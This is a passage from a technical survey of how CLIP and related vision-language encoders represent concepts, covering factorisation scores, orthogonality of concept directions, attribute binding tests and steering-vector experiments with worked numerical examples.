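R² = 1 − Σ ‖z − (u₁ + … + u_k)‖² / Σ ‖z‖²

where z is the centred embedding of one image, u₁ to u_k are the vectors for its k concept values, and both sums run over all images. A score of 1 means exact factorisation. In the earlier two-by-two grid with the odd "red house", the four residuals are each 0.2 long and the squared distances from the mean add up to 6.88, so before whitening R² would be 1 − 0.16/6.88, or 0.98.

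Whitening stops one strong concept from hiding another's failure to factor. Uselis and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional embedding that varies greatly with one concept and contains no information about the other. Its R² is 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 afterwards. The second figure is close to one half because whitening gives both dimensions equal weight, and the sum explains one almost completely and the other hardly at all. An intermediate score after whitening can therefore mean that every concept factors moderately well, or that some factor well and others do not.

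Pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a randomly initialised encoder scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset. Even an untrained encoder scores above zero because pictures with the same background share many pixels, and the network preserves some of that similarity. Training clearly improves the factorisation, but the sum still leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so the effect of changing one concept in these images must depend to some extent on the others. The score does not show which concepts are responsible. On PUG-Animal, 132 of the 138 values are backgrounds or animals, so failing completely to factor size or texture would barely lower the score.

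Uselis and colleagues subtracted the sums and looked for patterns in the unexplained remainder, but it was spread over many directions with none dominant. Adding one correction vector would therefore not repair the factorisation. Some of the spread may come from whitening, which evens out the variation in advance.

### Factorisation and unseen combinations

In the same study, Uselis and colleagues checked whether models with a higher R² are better at recognising new combinations. For each concept, they trained a classifier on a tenth of the combinations and tested it on unseen ones. Models with higher R² were more accurate on all three datasets, and the untrained encoder came last on both measures. The relation held when the share of combinations used for training varied from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also held for DINO, a family of image encoders trained without captions, so matching images with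 text is not necessary for this structure.

The link between accuracy and R² is real, but it is weaker evidence of causation than it may seem. A better encoder could do well on both measures for unrelated reasons. In addition, the classifiers that determine accuracy also define the space in which Uselis and colleagues compute R². R² rises as these classifiers receive more training data, although the ranking of the models stays the same.

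A further experiment used captions instead of trained classifiers to label images in ImageNet-AO, where each label is an adjective and a noun. The 80 adjectives and 80 nouns allow 6,400 combinations, but there are only 3,243 images, so Uselis and colleagues could not average over every combination and instead found the vectors by solving a system of linear equations. Again, models with higher R² were more accurate. However, the link does not hold image by image. SigLIP 2, a later version of SigLIP, correctly labelled some of the images that fitted the sum worst, most of which had an R² below 0.10. So such a model can recognise an adjective and a noun in an embedding that is not close to the sum of the two.

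### Angles between concepts

The orthogonality theorem predicts that steps between values of one concept are at right angles to steps between values of another. To test this, Uselis and colleagues take the vector for each value, subtract the average over all values of that concept, and scale the result to length one. They then average the absolute cosine between every value of one concept and every value of another. Any step between two colours is a combination of the colour vectors, so if the vectors of two concepts are orthogonal, their steps are too. This test uses the full embedding space, without the projection or whitening of the R² measurement.

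The average cosine between values of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained models and 0.32 in the untrained encoder, so training moves the concepts close to right angles, but not all the way. For comparison, two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The average cosine between values of the same concept was 0.53 to 0.55.

The comparison with values of the same concept is less informative, because centring produces part of the difference. If a concept has only two values, their centred vectors are opposites and the absolute cosine is always 1. With three vectors of equal length, the average is at least 0.5. With many values this effect disappears, and the difference shrinks. On ImageNet-AO, CLIP ViT-L/14 had an average absolute cosine of 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives. The untrained encoder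 had about 0.49 in all three cases.

The effect of a cosine of 0.1 on an edit depends on the lengths of the vectors, which the scaling removes. Suppose that changing the background moves an embedding by 5 and changing the size of an animal moves it by 0.5. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.1, the background edit also moves the embedding by 0.5 along the size direction, as much as a complete change of size. The size edit moves the embedding by only 0.05 along the background direction, which is negligible. Averages over many pairs can also hide a few pairs with a much larger overlap, such as a particular animal and its habitat.

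Some concepts need more than one direction. Uselis and colleagues counted the dimensions required to capture 95% of the variation among a concept's vectors. The six sizes in dSprites need only one, so a single vector applied at different strengths can make a shape larger or smaller. The ten vertical positions in MPI3D need four. Orientation in dSprites follows a slightly curved path in two dimensions, so a vector that turns a shape by a few degrees from one starting angle will be somewhat wrong from another. Unordered concepts such as animal or background need even more dimensions. An edit along one straight line can therefore be inaccurate for some concepts even when they do not overlap with anything else.

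### Ideal words as classifiers

Captions provide another test, because the theory predicts what should happen if we replace their embeddings with sums. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14 to label two sets of pictures with an attribute and an object. MIT-States shows objects in various states, and UT Zappos shows shoes. They compared three methods:

- **Full pairs.** Each image is compared with the caption of every attribute-object pair, for example "an image of a red car". MIT-States has 28,175 such pairs.
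- **Real words.** Separate captions for the attribute ("image of a red object") and the object ("image of a car") replace the pairs.
- **Ideal words.** The attribute and object vectors come from averaging the embeddings of the full pairs.

The last two methods need only 360 vectors for MIT-States, one for each attribute and each object. The percentages of correct labels were:

| Dataset | Method | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
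|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | full pairs | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 |
| MIT-States | real words | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| MIT-States | ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 |
| UT Zappos | full pairs | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| UT Zappos | real words | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| UT Zappos | ideal words | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

If caption embeddings factored exactly, classifying with ideal words would give each image the same label as classifying with full pair embeddings. The accuracies differ, so the embeddings do not factor exactly. On MIT-States, dropping the part of each embedding that does not fit the sum of ideal words raised pair accuracy from 7.7% to 11.5%, perhaps because many of the 28,175 captions describe odd combinations that were rare in CLIP's training data. On UT Zappos, dropping it lowered pair accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%, so for shoes the pair captions seem to contain something that the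 separate vectors lack.

Ideal words beat real words on every measure, although both methods use the same encoder and the same number of vectors. This favours finding a direction by averaging over many captions instead of using the embedding of a single word or short phrase. However, all the pair accuracies are low, and a method that labels only one picture in nine correctly gives limited assurance about any single direction.

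Repeated words alone can make caption embeddings factor to some extent, so Trager and colleagues also plotted "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words. They found roughly parallel edges between the male and female terms. This is suggestive, but a three-dimensional plot overstates how well the embeddings factor. Six exactly factored embeddings in a two-by-three grid fit into three dimensions, so the plot can show all of the factored part but leaves out much of any remainder.

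### A statistical test for structure

Averaging produces a vector for every label, even if the embeddings contain no corresponding concept. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts without labels and tests whether the embeddings favour any directions by comparing them with a cloud of points spread evenly in all directions.

They first apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation and gives each image a coordinate along each one. They put all the coordinates on the same scale so that the stretched shape of the shell isn't mistaken for a concept, and leave out the leading direction, which mostly reflects the mean. They then measure structure with two statistics. Kurtosis is high if most images have coordinates near zero and a few have very large ones, as expected for a concept absent from most images. The Varimax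 statistic is high if some rotation of the axes gives each image a few large coordinates and many small ones.

Zhao and colleagues rotated each image's coordinates at random, independently of the other images, and recomputed both statistics many times to see what values chance would produce. For ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet photographs, the real values lay far outside the range of the rotated versions. The p-values were 0.62 and 0.81 for pictures of pure noise, and 0.55 and 0.60 for random numbers in place of embeddings, so the test gave no false positives on either control.

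The result shows that concept directions in CLIP are not just patterns in noise, but it does not identify the concepts. Any group of similar images creates a preferred direction, including a group that shares a watermark. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not deal with structured noise.

They also use the Varimax rotation to extract concepts. Their theorem guarantees that it finds the true concepts if the strengths of different concepts vary independently across images and have heavy tails. Age and glasses, which are correlated in ordinary photographs, would violate this condition. The extracted directions are always orthogonal because Varimax rotates directions that are already orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not evidence of separability. The averaged vectors of Uselis and colleagues did not have to be orthogonal.

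Zhao and colleagues then used the directions to counter misleading correlations. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds usually appear in front of water, and CLIP relies on the background. They reduced ViT-B/32 embeddings to 50 concepts and matched each concept with captions that combined a bird and a background. If a concept's best-matching captions shared a background but named different birds, they set that concept to zero. Accuracy in the worst group, such as land birds over water, rose from 38.1% to 60.7%, and average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 89.6%. Reducing the embeddings to 50 concepts without removing any gave 39.0% in the worst group, so the gain came from removing concepts.

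On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the target was hair colour and the unwanted concept was glasses. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and the reduction to 50 concepts alone raised it to 74.9%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 7.0 to 7.5 points. Backgrounds evidently influenced CLIP's labels for birds more than glasses influenced its labels for hair.

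The removal experiments test whether CLIP's classification depends on a direction, which the geometry alone cannot show. Adding a vector d to an image embedding changes its score against a caption y by d · y, before the embedding is rescaled to length one. If d · y is the same for every caption under comparison, CLIP's probabilities do not change, even if the images vary widely along d and a trained classifier can read a concept from it perfectly. Camera height in MPI3D could be such a case, and a high R² would not reveal it.

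Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not take image embeddings as input, so measuring them does not directly show how its edits will behave. Even in a generator that does use CLIP image embeddings, moving along a well-separated direction could have no effect on the image or change several things at once.

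## Experiments that change the image or the caption

Researchers can also change the input to find out how an encoder responds to one concept. They embed a caption such as "a red cube on a table", replace "red" with "blue", embed the new caption and measure the distance between the two embeddings. The captions form a minimal pair because they differ only in colour. A complete test also includes a control edit that keeps the meaning, such as "on a table, a red cube", because rewording moves the embedding too. If the control edit moves the embedding as far as the new colour does, the encoder responds no more to the colour than to the phrasing.

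### Changing the caption

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of vision-language models, measures how far the vector at the EOS marker in CLIP ViT-B/32 moves when a caption's colour or relation changes. Across 2,400 colour changes, the cosine between the old and new vectors was 1.000 at the input, where the marker's vector does not yet depend on the other words. It was 0.997 after six layers and 0.943 (an angle of about 19 degrees) after the twelfth and last. Across 1,491 relation changes, the final cosine was 0.992 (about 7 degrees). Centring would widen both angles but leave the distance between the old and new vectors unchanged, so changing the relation would still move the vector much less than changing the colour.

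These figures lack a control. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal et al., 2024) provides one by using three captions per example: an original, a paraphrase with the same meaning in different words, and a negative that keeps nearly all the original words but changes the meaning. For the original "A tractor and two boats beside the water", the negative puts the tractor and boats far from the water. The text encoder passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the negative. An encoder with random distances would pass a third of the time, because each of the three pairs of captions would be equally likely to be the closest.

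The table gives the percentage of examples passed by CLIP, by ViT-bigG (the OpenCLIP model that SDXL uses), and by four graduate students who each judged 150 examples.

| Change in the negative caption | Examples | CLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two objects swapped | 245 | 19.7 | 29.8 | 96.7 |
| two attributes swapped | 666 | 33.0 | 52.1 | 93.3 |
| relation replaced | 1,406 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 96.7 |
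| attribute replaced | 788 | 59.1 | 72.8 | 98.3 |
| object replaced | 1,652 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 95.0 |

CLIP does well when the negative caption names a different object, but it scores below chance when the negative caption swaps two objects, because the similar wording outweighs the different meaning. Text-only language models also have this weakness, and the best of those that Dumpala and colleagues compared scored 49% on swapped attributes. The test is severe because a paraphrase changes many words while a swap changes only their order, so a model can fail it even if the swap changes the embedding.

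A concept direction built from two sets of captions can encode a difference in phrasing between the sets, just as Ekin and Gandelsman's age direction encoded gender because its prompts were badly matched.

### Changing the photograph

In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) tested CLIP's image encoder with nine edits that mostly preserve an image's content: noise, blur, colour jitter, a mirror flip, elastic distortion, a perspective change, a brightness and contrast change, replacing small blocks with random pixels, and a single edit that shifts, scales and rotates the image. They applied each edit to photographs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, and embedded the results with CLIP ViT-B/32.

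The paper measures how far an edit shifts the embedding by the cosine and the straight-line distance between the original and edited embeddings. For embeddings of length one, each can be calculated from the other, because the squared distance is 2 − 2 · cosine. The paper also compares the attention maps of the encoder's final layer before and after the edit. Three other measures (patch similarity, edge preservation and detail preservation) compare the pixels of the two pictures and do not involve CLIP. The overall ranking of the edits averages these pixel measures with the others, so it does not reflect embedding shifts alone.

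Noise moved the embedding clearly further than any other edit. Blur, block replacement and colour jitter came next, while flipping, elastic distortion and changing the brightness and contrast had the least effect. The paper is inconsistent about perspective changes, whose effect is described as drastic in one place and minimal in another.

The ranking depends partly on how strong each change was. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.88, presumably as a fraction of the full brightness range, and Dahal and colleagues report that only people could still make out the remaining details. Brightness and contrast changed by at most 0.2. Milder noise might well have ranked lower.

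The study used 13,312 images for the cosine and the distance, 2,000 for the other measures and only 50 for one consistency check. The two larger samples are enough for stable averages. The bigger limitations are that the study covers one model and one image collection, and that it has only the control half of a minimal-pair test. Without an edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing a dog with a cat, there is no way to tell whether the shift caused by blur is large or small.

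A small shift in an image's embedding is not always desirable. Mirroring a photograph turns "a dog to the left of a chair" into "a dog to the right of a chair", so an encoder that gives both images the same embedding loses a difference in meaning. A large shift also doesn't imply that CLIP can match the change with a description of it. *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025) reports that CLIP and SigLIP have significant difficulty with simple transformations, such as rotation and brightness changes, that people easily recognise and describe.

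### Surface edits against negation

In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (April 2026), Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri introduce Concept Separation Curves, a method that compares a change of meaning with a control and gives the result as a single number. For each sentence in a collection, they create as many as three copies with an extra article ("a" or "the") at a random place and as many as three with an extra "not". Both edits add one word, but only "not" should change the meaning much. They compute the cosine between the embeddings of each copy and the original, and plot one smoothed curve for the articles and one for the negations.

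Each curve has a total area of 1, and the overlap is the area under both. It ranges from 0, when the curves are completely separate, to 1, when they are identical. For example, 80% of the article copies might have a cosine above 0.9 and 20% between 0.8 and 0.9, compared with 30% and 70% of the negated copies. The overlap is the sum of the smaller shares in each range, 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Keuren and colleagues tested six text encoders on Dutch and English sentences: TF-IDF (based on word counts), fastText, GroNLP, LaBSE, MPNet and RobBERTa. They did not test CLIP, so the results are evidence about the method, not about CLIP.

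GroNLP, a Dutch model, separated the two edits almost perfectly on short Dutch descriptions of skills, with an overlap of 0.02. On English survey questions, its overlap was 0.88, and LaBSE did best, with 0.35. MPNet's overlap was at least 0.95 on every collection. With fastText, the negated Dutch skill descriptions stayed closer to the originals than those with an extra article did. The separation was weaker for longer sentences, where one added word makes less difference. On Dutch web text, GroNLP's overlap rose from 0.09 for short sentences to 0.29 for sentences of all lengths.

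The method has some weaknesses that matter for applying it to CLIP. Inserting "not" at a random place often produces ungrammatical text, and an extra article can itself change the meaning. Keuren and colleagues point out that the overlap would also be 0 if the articles moved the embedding far and the negations hardly moved it, so the number should be read alongside the plot. Pooling all sentences also discards the pairing between the two distances measured for each sentence. If the embeddings of short sentences move easily and those of long ones do not, the curves can overlap even though "not" moves every sentence's embedding further than an article does. Comparing the two distances sentence by sentence would avoid this.

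*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption 39.2% of the time on the COCO photographs in NegBench, a benchmark for negation, where guessing would score 25%. This suggests that CLIP responds weakly to "not", which could be checked without images by using Concept Separation Curves for its text encoder.

### Swapped attributes

The captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words and differ only in which colour goes with which shape. Linking each attribute to the right object is called attribute binding. If the embedding does not encode which object has which colour, an edit to one object's colour cannot succeed.

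Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) made the problem widely known in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They gave models an image and two captions, for example "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same phrase with the adjectives swapped. CLIP chose the right caption in 62% of 28,748 such cases, where guessing would get 50%. It got 63% of 23,937 cases with swapped relations, such as a horse eating grass or grass eating a horse. They concluded that CLIP behaves much like a bag of words, a list of words that ignores their order. But BLIP, another vision-language model, got 88% of the attribute cases right, so not all models of the time failed this way.

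Yuksekgonul et al. attributed CLIP's poor sensitivity to word order to its training. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, most models still matched images with captions almost as well as before. A training batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in different arrangements, so the contrastive objective gives little reason to encode the arrangement. To test this explanation, they continued training CLIP with closely similar images and captions with words swapped in each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attributes and 81% on relations. Its accuracy at picking the true COCO caption from among scrambled versions rose from 46% to 86%. This last gain is weaker evidence, because a model could achieve it by favouring grammatical captions regardless of the image.

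The bag-of-words result concerns the score between an image and a caption. A low score could arise because the encoders discard the binding of attributes to objects or because they store it in ways that do not match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the two encoders separately on artificial two-object scenes from CLEVR (simple coloured shapes) and from two sets of rendered animals, PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE. Colour correlates with position in PUG:SPAR, a shortcut that PUG:SPARE removes.

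Given an image and two captions, CLIP chose the correct caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on the three sets, close to guessing. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each object to read its attribute from one kind of embedding alone. The probe for "cube", for instance, had to output "red" for a red cube next to a blue sphere. No attribute-object pair in the test set had appeared in training.

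| Scenes | Right caption, original CLIP | Probe on image embeddings | Probe on text embeddings | Right caption, text embeddings remapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The figure of 0.58 for CLEVR comes from the test set of the remapping experiment. The binding is evidently present in both embeddings. The paper's baseline for the probes, 12% from guessing among eight colours, is too low, because an embedding that recorded only which two colours occur would already allow 50%. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on these still reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. CLIP's scores are clearly higher, though for text the margin is smaller than the comparison with 12% suggests.

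As the number of objects in a scene rose, probe accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for images but stayed above 0.8 for text. In a separate search task, the images showed many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contained one red sphere. A classifier on the image embeddings detected the red sphere among up to 35 objects with more than 80% accuracy, while matching the images with captions did no better than chance.

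A simple model shows how the binding can be present on both sides and still be lost in the score. Let c and c′ be the parts of the image and text embeddings that record which colours and shapes occur. Let s be +1 for "red cube and blue sphere" and −1 for the reverse. Suppose that the image embedding is c + s·u and the text embedding is c′ + s′·v, where u and v are at right angles to c and c′. The score is then

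c · c′ + s s′ (u · v)

so the correct caption beats the swapped one by 2(u · v). A probe can read s from the image along u and s′ from the text along v, but if u and v are at right angles, both captions receive the same score.

Consistent with this, the cosine between the weights of the image and text probes was only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three sets. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a matrix to multiply the text embeddings, using swapped captions and keeping both encoders fixed. This method, LABCLIP, produced the accuracies in the last column of the table and raised the cosines to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65. On the attribute test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, accuracy rose much less, from 63% to 69%. LABCLIP also classified images of single objects slightly worse than CLIP did.

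The probes do not show that CLIP follows a general rule for binding colours to shapes. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, small networks learned to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes. When scenes contained colour-shape combinations the networks had never seen, probes could usually recover the right colours and shapes from the predicted embedding. But for CLIP's image embeddings, they recovered the right combinations at most 20% of the time. If each combination has its own largely unpredictable component, a vector that corrects the binding for red cubes may do nothing for green cylinders.

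### Whether a single vector can hold the binding

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem lies deeper than CLIP's training. They claim to prove that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent both the content of images and the binding of attributes. Their argument has four steps:

1. An image of a car and a ball must score high against "car" and "ball" and low against all other objects. The position that maximises this combination is in the direction of the sum of the two single-object embeddings.
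2. Images of one object with different attributes must stay close together. An attribute therefore adds only a small shift, i(car, red) = (1 − δ) · i(car) + p · t(red), where i and t are image and text embeddings.
3. The size of p depends only on δ and on the angle between the object and the attribute. If red is equally typical of cars and balls, p is the same for both.
4. The embedding of a red car with a black ball is then proportional to (1 − δ)(i(car) + i(ball)) + p · t(red) + q · t(black). A black car with a red ball gives exactly the same sum.

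The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on steps 1 and 2. Step 1 only requires that some scores exceed others, which many positions satisfy, but the proof replaces this requirement with a single best position. In step 2, "red" shifts every object in the same direction. If it shifted cars and balls in slightly different directions, the two sums would differ. Kang and colleagues added random noise to the shifts, and the two embeddings still had a cosine of about 1. However, their condition for binding only requires a cosine below 1, and a small difference can be enough for a linear probe to tell the embeddings apart.

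Some models trained from scratch are a counterexample. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* describes pairs of encoders trained on synthetic scenes, with the same kind of contrastive objective and cosine scores as CLIP. With 125,000 possible objects, recognition of unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the training data included 40% of the objects instead of 30%. These models also recognised individual concepts. In their embeddings, an object's concepts interact by multiplication as well as addition, whereas the sum in step 4 allows only addition. The proof is therefore better read as describing a purely additive space. CLIP is close enough to additive for the proof to be relevant, but the limit does not apply to every possible model.

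Kang and colleagues' repair avoids the single vector. They compute the cosine between every token of the caption and every patch of the image, which gives a map of 30 by 197 numbers. They replace the rows for words such as "above" with fixed random patterns, one for each meaning, and a small convolutional network turns the map into a score. The version with COCO training data compares with its base model, CLIP ViT-B/16, as follows:

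| Test | Guessing | CLIP | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind (attributes) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Natural Colors Dataset (attributes) | 50.0 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| Visual Genome attribution | 50.0 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| WhatsUp (positions) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| NegBench, COCO part (negation) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

The LABCLIP map helps on every binding test, but accuracy on CLEVR-bind is still low, and NegCLIP does better on Visual Genome (72.4%). The map also lowers classification accuracy, from 67.7% to 43.7% on a set of flower photographs. Kang and colleagues state that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot solve the binding problem, but the LABCLIP results contradict this for two-object scenes, where one matrix was enough. The results are encouraging for image generators that read token embeddings, because they suggest that the separate vectors retain distinctions that are hard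 to use in the pooled embedding.

### Distance and direction

The distance between the embeddings of a minimal pair measures how sensitive the encoder is to the change, but not the direction in which the embedding moves. Suppose that changing "red" to "blue" moves the embedding of a car caption by (2, 0) and that of a house caption by (0, 2). Both distances are 2, so the encoder is equally sensitive to the change in both captions. But the two moves are at right angles, so no single red-to-blue vector fits both.

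Image encoders can be better at detecting that two arrangements of the same parts differ than at selecting the arrangement that matches a query. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026), one version of DINOv2 scored 74.6% on detection but 30.2% on selection. Three CLIP models scored between 12.6% and 13.8% on selection. Across all the encoders, standard geometric measures of the embeddings did not predict selection scores.

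Koishigarina and colleagues' probes support the same point within CLIP. Swapping colours reliably changes the embeddings from both encoders, but the directions that reveal the swap in image embeddings are nearly unrelated to those in text embeddings. Adding a "red cube, not blue cube" vector from captions to an image embedding would therefore mostly move it along a direction that does not encode which colour belongs to which object in image embeddings.

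Minimal pairs can still supply candidate directions if researchers keep the whole difference vector for each pair, not only its length. They then need to test the average difference by adding it to embeddings that were not used to compute it.

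## Experiments that add a concept vector to an embedding

In steering, researchers add a concept vector, called a steering vector, to new embeddings and measure the effect on the target concept and on others.

### The procedure

The vector usually comes from a difference of means. For the concept "old", the procedure is:

1. Collect two sets of captions or images that differ in age and, as far as possible, in nothing else. The captions could be "a photo of an old teacher" and "a photo of a young teacher", repeated for many professions.
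2. Embed both sets with the same encoder and centre them by subtracting that encoder's mean embedding.
3. Average each set and subtract: d = mean(old) − mean(young).
4. Take an embedding x that played no part in the first three steps, choose a strength α, and compute x′ = x + α · d.
5. Rescale x′ to the length of x.
6. Score x and x′ against captions for the target concept and against a panel of captions for other concepts, and record how much each score changes.

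Centring does not affect d if both sets come from one encoder, because the mean cancels in step 3. It matters when there is only one set, as for a concept like "dog" that has no natural opposite. Researchers then often subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the concept's examples, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes for language models. Without this subtraction, concept vectors point in similar directions. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), the uncentred concept vectors of one CLIP model had an average pairwise cosine of 0.69. Adding the raw vector for one concept would therefore raise the score of a typical other concept about 70% as much as its own.

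*Hide and Seek* (2026) models each embedding as the centre of its modality plus an offset for the concept, and assumes that the offset is the same for images and text. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) centres each modality separately. It builds each concept vector from several caption templates and subtracts a mean computed over the 13,000 most frequent words in COCO captions, then subtracts a different mean from the image embeddings. The shared offset is a convenient but strong assumption, and experiments that add text vectors to image embeddings test it.

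### Controls and the off-target table

The vector d is the average "old" embedding minus the average "young" one, so adding it at a strength of 1 moves the average "young" embedding exactly onto the average "old" one. A test on the same examples will therefore look good on average even if the vector works nowhere else. Researchers need to test the vector in contexts they did not use to compute it, such as other professions or scenes.

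They also need random vectors of the same length for comparison, because any step changes every score a little. A concept's score is the dot product of the embedding with some vector, which we can call the concept's readout. In 512 dimensions, a random step of length 0.1 typically changes the dot product with a readout of length one by 0.1/√512, or about 0.004. Suppose that steps of this length, added to held-out portraits, change the scores as follows (multiplied by 100):

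| Added vector | "old" score | "glasses" score | "smiling" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | +8.0 | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| glasses | +0.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| random (typical size) | ±0.4 | ±0.4 | ±0.4 |

Adding the "old" vector also affects glasses, by six times the typical random effect. Its effect on smiling is within the range of chance. Adding the "glasses" vector barely changes age, so the entanglement runs in only one direction. A single cosine between the two concepts could not show this asymmetry.

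Repeating the experiment at several values of α shows whether the results in such a table depend on one arbitrary choice. Comparing vectors of equal length can also be unfair, because one may disturb unrelated concepts far more than another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a study of language models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) adjust the strength of every vector, including random ones, until each changes the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, and then compare the effects on the target. In CLIP, a set of unrelated captions could take the place of the neutral text.

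How well two groups of examples separate can indicate in advance whether a vector built from them is likely to work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects the examples from 36 datasets onto the line through the two groups' means. The further apart the groups lie on this line, relative to their spread, the stronger the steering effect tends to be and the fewer examples move the wrong way. If the groups overlap, one fixed step cannot suit every example.

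*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes examples of both clean and unclean edits. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct an embedding from a few active features out of many, raises one feature and converts the result back into a CLIP embedding. When "germany" was raised for a photograph of an Irish police vehicle, the original remained the closest match in an image search, but the second closest changed from an Irish to a German police vehicle. Raising "bearded", "glasses" or "blonde" changed the probabilities CLIP assigned to a person's gender. This is reasonable for beards, which are good evidence that a person is a man. Glasses are much weaker evidence, so a large change would suggest that CLIP, or the feature, reflects a correlation in the training data.

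### Adding a concept and reading it out

Adding an "old" vector to an embedding can also have an unintended effect on the score for glasses, equal to the vector's dot product with the glasses readout times the strength of the addition. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes the same relation in language models, where the effect of an added vector depends on its projection through the matrix that turns activations into word scores. In CLIP, the caption embeddings take the place of that matrix.

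In the slanted grid, the best vector for reading colour differed from the best one to add. Correlated variation within each group can have the same effect. Suppose that old and young faces differ only along the first axis of a plane, with a mean difference of (2, 0), and that the second axis records lighting. Among photographs of people of the same age, both coordinates vary with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. A good classifier subtracts part of the lighting coordinate to cancel the noise that the two share. The formula for this classifier, known as Fisher's discriminant, is

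w = Σ⁻¹ · (mean(old) − mean(young))

where Σ is the covariance within each group. Here it gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.6). This is the best vector for detecting age, but adding it to an embedding would also change the lighting. Adding (2, 0) would not.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of vectors between these two in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering vectors lay at the mean difference, or closer to it than the best detection vectors did, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. This result applies only partly to CLIP, because a language model processes the added vector through many further layers, while a final CLIP embedding goes straight into a dot product. If the only aim is to raise one caption's score, the shortest step is along the readout. The reason to prefer the mean difference in CLIP is that it points from one group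 of real embeddings towards another.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* shows that adding a concept vector to an embedding in MetaCLIP-2, a CLIP model, can favor an unintended combination of concepts at intermediate strengths. The experiment adds a cat-to-dog vector in small steps to the embedding of "a photo of one cat" and scores the result against a collection of images. Ideally, probability would move from each cat picture to its dog counterpart, for example from "cat and bicycle" to "dog and bicycle". With plain addition, a picture containing both a cat and a dog became the top match partway through. Similarly, halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog", a black-and-white dog is far more likely than at either end.

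The paper proposes dual steering, a method that recomputes the step as the embedding moves, taking into account how the embeddings of the currently likely images vary. Dual steering disturbed the other concepts less than plain addition did, as judged by the two off-target measures described earlier and the total probability on the cat-dog pairs. But plain addition did much better when the added vector was an ordinary mean difference of caption embeddings. The total probability on the pairs then stayed nearly constant and the off-target distribution barely shifted, although the ranking could still change. At least some of the off-target effect in such experiments therefore comes from the choice of vector.

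### The cost of holding another concept fixed

The simplest case is one in which the same unit vector serves for adding and reading a concept. Let u be this vector for "old" and w the one for "glasses", with a cosine of c between them. Adding u raises the age score by 1 and the glasses score by c. Shen and colleagues' correction, u − c · w, leaves the glasses score unchanged but raises the age score by only 1 − c². The shortest step that raises it by a full 1 and still protects the glasses score is

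δ = (u − c · w) / (1 − c²)

Its length is 1/√(1 − c²), which equals 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between u and w.

For c = 0.6, we can place u at (1, 0) and w at (0.6, 0.8). The step is then (1, −0.75). Its dot product with u is 1, its dot product with w is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and its length is 1.25. The length grows quickly as the two directions approach each other:

| Cosine | Angle | Change in the other score without correction | Length of the corrected step |
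|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.99 | 7.09 |

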